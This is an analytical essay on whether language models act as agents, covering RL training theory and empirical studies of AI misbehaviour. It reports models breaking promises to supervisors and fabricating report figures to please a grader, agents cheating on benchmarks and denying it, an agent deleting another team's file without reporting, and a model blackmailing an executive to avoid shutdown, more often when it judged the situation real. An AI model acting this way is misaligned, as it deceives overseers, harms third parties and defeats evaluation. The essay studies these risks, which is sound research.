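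Something can have effects without being an agent. A cat that walks across a keyboard could send a payment by accident, but if the payment were refused, the cat wouldn't find money in another account. The system at the company does that, and it would probably try something else if the savings were empty too. It acts differently in different circumstances, but its actions tend towards the same result.

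Premise 4 also fails here. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes what it calls language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. The surrounding program specifies how the model uses those files to decide what the agent does. If there is an agent here, it is the whole system of model, files and program, so someone who examined only the model or only the files would miss it.

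Shalizi tells a story to show how closely early AI resembled an office, but it also makes the same point about wholes and parts. In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer was on back order. They wrote the program's parts on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one small function when called on, and together they proved the theorems. Questioning the youngest child, who was nine, about her card could not have revealed that the group was searching for a proof.

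Real systems work much like the bank example. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) counts them as agents because they act without supervision, both to learn about their surroundings and to achieve their goals. Lazar thought at the time that they could not yet plan well enough to run unsupervised when the stakes were high. By early 2026, according to RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026), people with no special training were using OpenClaw, a system launched by the programmer Peter Steinberger, to answer their email and manage their files, and some let it write new code and apply it.

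Shalizi wrote in his notebook that a more constructive person would ask of the library analogy "how far it can be pushed and where precisely it breaks down". The loop looks like one place where it breaks down, because a catalogue gets no feedback on whether the reader got the book.

### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald also test the library comparison by asking where the meaning of a model's words comes from. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because she means it to. The same word in the 423rd copy of her book also refers to him, but only because it was copied from the word she wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call the first kind of meaning basic and the second derivative. Libraries and photocopiers can produce only words with derivative meaning, while a librarian can also produce words with basic meaning.

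Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model can write a new sentence without refuting the library view. They imagine a crude program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another at random. "Plato was born in 1564" is false, and possibly new, but it makes sense because the program copied both the name and the sentence structure from people who meant something by them. A program that picked single words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, which they compare to wind blowing sand into letters. They think language models are more like the name-swapping program, since models trained on sensible text write sensibly and models trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

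Names that a model invents are harder to explain. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, and took part in the Committee of Public Safety before being executed. This is evidently Robespierre, but it is unlikely that anyone had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model probably didn't copy the connection. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that both the names and the things named are new. They expected models to manage this but did not measure how reliably they do.

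A defender of the library view could say that some person's intentions give the name its meaning. A precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has thought about, but the number still means something because the thermometer's makers intended every reading to. A model's makers might give its words meaning in the same way. But suppose that one team builds a model for conversation and another builds an identical model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre only when the first team's model wrote it. The user's intentions don't help either if a random process typed the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader's role is a more promising explanation, although a reader can also make sense of marks in the sand.

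In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) avoid the puzzle altogether. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. A drawback of this view is that it implies a chatbot's correct directions to the railway station have no literal meaning.

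The simplest explanation of the name "Marion Starlight" is that the model intended it to refer to Robespierre, which would make the model more like a librarian than a library. Whether that explanation is true depends on what it takes to have an intention. Whether the model has intentions matters less to how dangerous it is than one might expect, because a system could name things without harming anyone, and the bank would send the £4,200 even if "funds" in the model's output referred to nothing.

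### What the intentional stance allows

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance as a way of deciding when to talk about beliefs and desires. Taking this stance towards something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. His best-known example is a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, but does far better by assuming that it wants to win and looking for its best move.

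The stance is justified only if it predicts better or more simply than the alternatives. Gravity explains a falling apple as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it also predicts the apple's motion correctly in unusual cases. But explaining a woman's coffee purchase by describing her cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that she wants coffee and believes the shop sells it, and for most purposes it would predict little more. This requirement is useful because people are quick to see minds where there are none, even in clouds, whose behavior the weather explains. In his essay on the four versions of the framing, Farrell cites the anthropologist Scott Atran's idea that human brains readily detect agents in faces on clouds and voices in the wind.

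The system at the company passes the test, at least for the length of its task. Someone who assumes that it wants to pay the roofer and believes there is money in savings can predict the transfer without knowing any of the model's billions of internal numbers. The stance justifies attributing a goal to the system only as far as its behavior supports, so it would be a mistake to predict that the system will worry about the tax bill or still want to pay roofers next week.

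Some philosophers, called interpretationists, go further and hold that having beliefs, desires and intentions is just behaving in a way that is well explained by supposing one has them. Lederman and Mahowald consider this view a serious possibility, though not an established truth, and argue that if it is correct, cases like Marion Starlight are evidence that models have such states. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if people produced such replies, we would naturally take them to be acting for reasons. He finds that treating the models this way predicts a good deal, but thinks it implausible that they really have desires to communicate.

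Even under interpretationism, saying that a model has beliefs doesn't imply that it is conscious, intelligent, or close to surpassing human beings, though people tend to assume it does. Lederman and Mahowald note that rabbits and spiders, which nobody expects to become superintelligent, have beliefs and desires too.

### Beliefs, consciousness and outcomes

Arguments about whether AI is "really" an agent often treat three questions as one: whether a model has beliefs, whether it is conscious, and whether its behavior is directed at outcomes. These questions can have different answers for the same system. A person who is awake but completely paralyzed has beliefs and experiences but can do almost nothing to act on them. A heat-seeking missile steers toward an aircraft and corrects its course when the aircraft turns, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

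Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of whether a model has beliefs into what it represents internally and how it is disposed to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses four tests for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should generally be true where one would expect the system to get things right, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects, and help produce the system's behavior. A model might fail the third test and still do harm. For example, it might use a fact about banks when it writes commands that empty a savings account, but ignore the same fact when it writes poems.

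For rogue-agent risk, the question about outcomes matters most. The fear is that a system will keep pursuing some result after people want it to stop, and will work around their attempts to stop it. A pilot chased by a missile needs to know how well it follows a turn, and doesn't need a theory of its beliefs to find out. Belief matters indirectly, because accurate information makes a system more dangerous. Consciousness would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat a system, but it wouldn't change the outcomes the system brought about.

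A system directed at an outcome is more dangerous the more kinds of obstacles it can get around and the longer it keeps trying. A thermostat is directed at an outcome but isn't dangerous, because it has only one way of warming a room and can't close a window that someone has left open. A language model connected to tools can pursue an outcome in unusually many ways, partly because it has learned from so many people's accounts of how they got things done. The description of models as cultural technologies therefore gives a reason to take the risk more seriously.

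A defender of the framing can accept all this and still doubt that such a system could go rogue. Its goal came from the company's request and disappears when the task ends. The goal may also be fragile. Farrell and Shalizi, citing Hägele and colleagues, claim that language models increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason, and that making the models larger does not readily fix this. A system like that might cause many accidents, but it would be bad at taking control from people, which would require it to hold on to one purpose through thousands of steps while others tried to stop it.

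This is a much better objection than the appeal to categories because it concerns what the systems do, but better systems could overcome it. Farrell and Shalizi published that essay in May 2026. By October they accepted that AI agents had solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's websites, both of which are difficult for a system that keeps losing track of what it is doing. Some disasters may also not need much persistence. Lazar thought that language model agents might soon make it possible to build autonomous cyberattackers, which he said would be "pretty catastrophic", though not a "rogue AI" worthy of science fiction.

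The point about borrowed goals is harder to answer. In the bank example, the system pursued the owner's goal by a means that nobody wanted, so she would probably call the system careless rather than rogue. A fully rogue agent would need a goal that no user had given it. The loop can carry such a goal from one step to the next, but it doesn't create one, so the goal would have to come from the model's training.

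## Does reinforcement learning make a model pursue outcomes?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, but this doesn't show that the trained model aims at a high score. Natural selection favours moths that leave many offspring, but a moth flying towards a mate has no idea of offspring. A model could likewise pick up high-scoring habits without aiming at the score. There is now some evidence that long training produces more than such habits, though it comes from a few models doing short tasks.

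### The two training objectives

In pretraining, the model earns a score for each document in its training text, equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave that document. Developers adjust the model, written π, to make the total as large as possible:

maximise Σ log π(*x*), summed over the human texts *x*.

Shalizi notes that this is a proper scoring rule, so a model can do no better than match the true frequencies. Suppose seven in ten letters in the training text begin "Dear Sir" and three begin "Dear Madam". The best-scoring model gives the two openings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Its score doesn't depend on what happens after somebody sends the letter.

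In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own output *y*, and a grader, which may be a person or a program, gives it a reward *r*(*y*). The simplest objective is to maximize the average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this objective leads to distribution collapse, even with a perfect grader. For example, if the grader gives "Dear Sir" 1 point and "Dear Madam" 0.9, the model with the highest average reward always writes "Dear Sir", even though the scores are close.

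Developers often prevent it by charging the model for moving away from its starting point, π₀:

maximise E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here E[*r*(*y*)] is the average reward over the model's own outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the same outputs, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence (it has nothing to do with the β in the sampling formula). The best possible model then has an exact form:

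π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. With a little algebra, the objective becomes β log *Z* − β · KL(π, π\*). Training can't change *Z*, so it can only improve the score by bringing π closer to π\*.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in a hundred tries, and the grader scores the correct answer 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.2, the factor exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the weight of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 1.48. The wrong answers together keep their weight of 0.99. Dividing by the total gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.60. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is above 0.99.

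### Reweighting human writing

The formula multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its reward, so an output that the starting model could not produce stays at probability zero, and two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative odds. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the training as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. They compare it to filtering, where a program discards unacceptable outputs and has the model generate replacements. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses their result to analyse a fine-tuned model as an updated predictor of text.

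This fits the cultural-technology framing well. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over text, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of text that graders liked more probable. In a footnote on feedback training, Shalizi asks when and how to "tilt" the distribution of a large body of text. Statisticians also use "exponential tilting" to mean multiplying probabilities by a factor like exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

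A tilted distribution can still pursue an outcome. Take all the moves that people have played in some chess position, and raise the probability of each according to how often it led to a win. The resulting distribution contains only human moves, but with enough tilting it plays to win, and an opponent could predict it well by looking for the best move. Korbak and colleagues place their result within a theory called control as inference, which describes intelligent decision-making in general as inference of this kind. So even if the training is Bayesian inference, the trained model may still be an agent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, from the start of a task to the end, where the reward reweights courses of action.

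The formula also describes an ideal that training may never reach, because a model can learn only from outputs it produces. If a task has twenty steps and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.1, it will complete the task on average once in 10²⁰ tries. The solution is in the model's distribution, but a developer who sampled a billion attempts a second would wait about three thousand years for one success.

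If training raises the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.9, the model completes the task about 12% of the time. The change at each step is moderate, but the trained model now regularly does something that nobody would ever have seen the starting model do. A reward for completing the whole task could not have taught it this, because no attempt would have earned the reward. The model has to learn the steps separately or in shorter tasks.

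*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four artificial symbol systems, including one based on a Rubik's cube and another on knitting instructions, so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then gave them problems that chained together two to five. Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Training also made the models, especially Llama and Gemma, worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

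Whether to call the result a new ability or a sharper old one is partly a matter of words, but it also matters in practice. A developer who tests a starting model on a dangerous twenty-step task and sees no success in a million attempts has learned little about what the same model will do after more training.

### Whether training adds abilities

Researchers disagree about how often training has this effect. Their usual measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has about a 92% chance of passing with 256 attempts.

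*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them with many attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the working behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning, so lucky guessing can't explain much of the result.

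A hypothetical example shows how training can raise a model's success rate on one attempt while lowering it over many. Before training, the model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.01. After training, it solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from about 10% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

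Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, found evidence to the contrary. Its researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems, and reported that it solved some that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, describes the more general position that unfamiliar tasks and enough training time can lead a model to discover new solutions. The survey suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit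 of its ability.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (summer 2026) explains how both sides could be right. It tracks individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model learned to solve some problems that it had missed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. The total number of problems it can solve can therefore fall while it is learning to solve new ones. When the researchers restricted training to one group of hard problems, the total on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

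*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the starting model rarely solved. Training uses a limited number of attempts, so the model can settle on a common wrong approach before the rare right one appears. If no attempt at a problem is correct, training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes overcoming this by choosing the order in which a model trains on problems.

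*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) still supports Yue and colleagues. It reports that in arithmetic, the training changed the distribution of the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

These findings do not fit the formula for π\* very closely. According to the formula, the penalty for divergence should preserve the starting model's variety. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their controlled comparisons, and when they added a small one, the model did about as well when given one attempt but much worse when given 128. Real training stops early, works from samples and uses the same parameters for all problems, so predictions from the formula alone may be wrong for a given run.

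The models in these experiments also differ greatly from the ones that worry people like Christiano. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they suggested that the limits of reinforcement learning might come from the lack of repeated interaction with an environment. Developers have since added a great deal of that interaction. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that developers train agents across about a million environments, and that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. One model, Beam, had under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Lambert adds that developers now include worked reasoning in the earlier stages of training, and that it is unclear whether a true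 base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists. An account of large models that concentrates on pretraining therefore leaves out much of how developers now make them.

The best case for extending the cultural-technology framing to reinforcement learning comes from Kim, Evans and colleagues (2026), who found internal debates in reasoning models. Human writing is full of interviews, cross-examinations and quarrels. Reinforcement learning apparently strengthened a habit of debate that the models had learned from this writing, because debating helped them get answers right. On this account, a reasoning model draws more heavily on human social life than a base model does.

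That is good evidence about where a model's methods come from. But training selected among those methods by score, and if monologue had produced more correct answers, training would have strengthened monologue instead. Disagreement inside a model also doesn't prevent it from pursuing one result, just as a company's board can argue and then vote to close a factory.

Resolving the dispute over new abilities would therefore tell us less about a model's goals than one might expect. A model that invents no new methods could still choose among human methods by how well they score, and some of those methods are dishonest.

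### Acting for the grader

Farrell and Shalizi's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how China's leaders rewarded or sidelined provincial officials according to measures such as economic growth, and how the officials looked for ways to manipulate the statistics. It also mentions Netflix researchers who tried to get a system to produce good art by maximising the hours people spent engaged with it. Farrell and Shalizi use these cases to argue that AI can't replace a bureaucracy, because a number seldom captures what people want. People who fear rogue AI make the same observation about training. They use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

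Reward hacking can be a blind habit. A programming model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without representing anyone who checks its work. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, has some representation of its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. It is like an official who finds out which figure his superiors are checking this year before reporting the harvest, rather than one who always inflates the harvest figure by a tenth.

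A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe. They generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents about a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and some other authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model following them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

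The researchers began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether a program should use single or double quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at successive points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When those other parties conflicted with one another, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run.

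In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish its programming task. According to one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

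| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint first considered that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the programming tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a separate test where the model could fabricate figures in regulatory reports.

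In the example of the roofer's bill, the only goal came from the company's owner. Here the model did the opposite of what its supervisor had asked and of what it recalled its developers wanting. It acted on a belief about what would score well, and the same checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well. The later checkpoint was far more responsive to the grader than the earlier one. A defender of the framing could say that the model was still conditioning on text, since its beliefs came from documents, but that is true of both checkpoints.

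The evidence comes only from one training run of one family of models, on short programming tasks. The researchers had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, and training on the documents could have changed the models in ways nobody noticed. However, they checked the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. On one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. In a second pair of models, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

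Reward-seeking would be hard to train away. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn to value honesty, or it may learn only that this grader checks for lies. Either lesson would improve its scores, but the model's behaviour would depend on which it had learned when it believed that nobody was checking. Some reward-seekers might value the score for its own sake, while others might seek approval to avoid modification or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues don't claim that all reward-seekers have the first motive, and their test can't distinguish between these motives.

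Learning to cheat may also affect a model's behaviour well beyond the original tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment with programming tasks of the kind the company uses in real training. A model that learned to cheat on them also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging research code, although nobody had trained it to. Developers can partly remedy this by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn cheating as a way of defying them. Højmark and colleagues caution that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

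Theory gives some reason to expect more reward-seeking as training grows more varied. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. If they run them all in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 10,000 chances to earn reward. If they spread them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one gets 100 chances, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very unlikely.

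*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a way to test such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers hope that measurements will provide common ground in a discussion that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments. If variety does favour reward-seeking, Lambert's figure of a million environments suggests that developers are creating the conditions for it, though their aim is to make agents more useful.

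### What incoherence rules out

Farrell and Shalizi have two replies to the claim that such models pursue outcomes. One is that a finished model is not an optimizer. This is correct, but the lac repressor, a bacterial switch, is not an optimizer either, and Shalizi says it has the kind of goal a thermostat has. Natural selection was the optimizer, and it produced a mechanism that responds to conditions in a way that serves an end. Reinforcement learning could produce something similar in a model.

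Their other reply, which has empirical support, is that models become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. Hägele and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, divide a model's errors into a systematic part, which recurs whenever the model repeats the task, and a random part, which varies between attempts. They define incoherence as the random part's share of the total error. A model that keeps failing in the same direction could be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time looks more like it is malfunctioning. The researchers found that incoherence rises as models reason for longer, and that in several settings larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones.

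The random share of error can rise while the errors shrink. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 3 grams too heavy on average, and its readings scatter around that average by 4 grams. Statisticians usually add errors as squares, so its total error is 9 + 16 = 25, of which 64% is random. A better scale reads 1 gram too heavy with a scatter of 2 grams, so its total is 1 + 4 = 5, of which 80% is random. The better scale is more "incoherent" even though both kinds of error are smaller. If a large model's errors are mostly random, that is therefore reassuring when the reason is that it makes very few systematic errors, but not when the reason is that it makes a great many random ones.

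The broken promises look quite coherent by the same arithmetic, if a kept promise counts as 0, a broken one counts as 1, and every run is a repeat of the same test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise in 87% of runs, which gives an average squared error of 0.87. The systematic part of that error was 0.87², or about 0.76, so only 13% of the error was random. The tasks were short, so this doesn't contradict a finding about long reasoning, but it does show that a model can be consistent about one thing throughout a short task.

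Incoherence most weakens the fear that a system will work patiently on one secret plan. If every step had to succeed and errors were independent, a model that got 99% of steps right would complete a thousand-step plan about once in 23,000 tries. Incoherence also weakens the idea that many copies of a model would cooperate on a hidden plan without communicating, since copies that diverge are unlikely to arrive at the same plan.

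Incoherence does not protect against accidents, because a system that behaves erratically while it has access to a bank account or a power station is dangerous even if it has no purpose of its own. It also offers little protection against plans that need only a few steps, or against rare successes in a system that people use constantly. If one session in a thousand stayed coherent long enough to do serious damage, a million sessions a day would include a thousand of them.

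The thousand-step calculation also assumes that an agent can't repair its mistakes. An agent in a loop sees the result of each step and can try again, so one error need not end the plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the misbehaviour of current models is "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly resembles that of systems that aim to perform well in training and evaluation. Its examples include writing a test's expected answers directly into a program and playing down problems in a report. Developers are also trying to make models more coherent, because an agent that loses track of its purpose can't finish long ordinary tasks either.

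## How do models behave when they act through tools?

The cultural-technology framing and the argument for rogue-agent risk imply different kinds of failure. If Farrell and colleagues are right, an agent should handle routine work but fail in unusual cases, because it will still give the usual answer. Asked to book a hotel for a guest in a wheelchair, it might pick a popular hotel that is up two flights of stairs. People who fear rogue agents expect failures that take some skill, such as getting the guest a suitable room by cancelling somebody else's booking.

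Neither side has forecast how often each kind of failure should happen, so counting failures can't settle the disagreement. But we can look at which kinds occur, and especially at whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

### What agents can finish

Agents have improved so fast that old impressions of them are of little use. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the new model of that name at its high-effort setting. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are only slightly older, scored about 21%. Freelance clients want something particular, so a blend of other people's projects would rarely satisfy them. Still, the best agent's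 work falls short of a professional's on nearly three in five projects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can finish. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This length is called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

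METR updated these measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on models' ability to help with AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold each year.

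The growth trend in models' time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete, is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months.

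Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, which casts doubt on benchmarks as a measure of what agents can do at work. If agents' performance at work simply lagged the benchmarks, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about eighteen months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

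One reason is probably that METR's usual tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

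Agents without a test to pass look most like the systems that Farrell and colleagues describe. A test lets an agent discard its first, ordinary idea and try another, but without one the agent has to judge which of its ideas are good. (The rejected evaluations may have been bad in some way other than blandness.) Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. One would expect this pattern from a system that is reliable on familiar tasks and fails on unfamiliar ones, though METR's figures don't show which tasks were familiar.

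### Cheating on tests

By the summer of 2026, cheating had become common enough to make the measurements unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's time horizon, which differ only in how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
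|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The same model can apparently manage a long day's work by one measurement and nearly seven weeks of work by another. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five of the most capable models a set of cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when the testers asked. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI used another language model to review the runs, and it treats its counts as lower bounds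 because that model may have missed some cases.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether models cheat because they don't understand that they are supposed to solve the problems themselves. The study used 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, all but one of the models cheated, for example by looking up a published solution. They passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. A stricter prompt, which listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

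Clear instructions stopped most of the cheating, but eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning than before it. The cheating also shifted from web searches to other methods. If a system only gave the usual answer, we wouldn't expect it to try another method when the rules prohibited the first. But the shift is an average over many models, so some of it may come from a change in which models were still cheating.

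The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary jobs. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

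GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A model would get that rate if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and in no others. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

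These models presumably learned from broadly similar human writing, so that writing probably doesn't explain why one of them cheats nearly eighty times as often as another. The difference more likely comes from later training, where some developers have worked harder to prevent reward hacking. It is also encouraging that the most capable models on the list are among those that cheat least, because cheating would rise with ability if a simple version of the rogue-agent picture were right.

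### When the model knows it is a test

Low rates like these are reassuring only if agents behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Researchers have worried about this since at least 2025, when Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, that let 16 models from several developers handle email at invented companies. In the most famous version, the agent read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat to the agent and the conflict with its assigned goal, the models did not blackmail him.

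The blackmail was competent, and no user had asked for it. But the researchers had written a story that gave the agent few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case outside a test. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The gap suggests that tests understate the danger, but the model itself decided which runs were real, and those runs may have differed from the others in other ways too.

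Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never blackmail anyone in this test. The scenario was famous by then, so a perfect score could mean either that a model had better aims or that it recognised the scenario.

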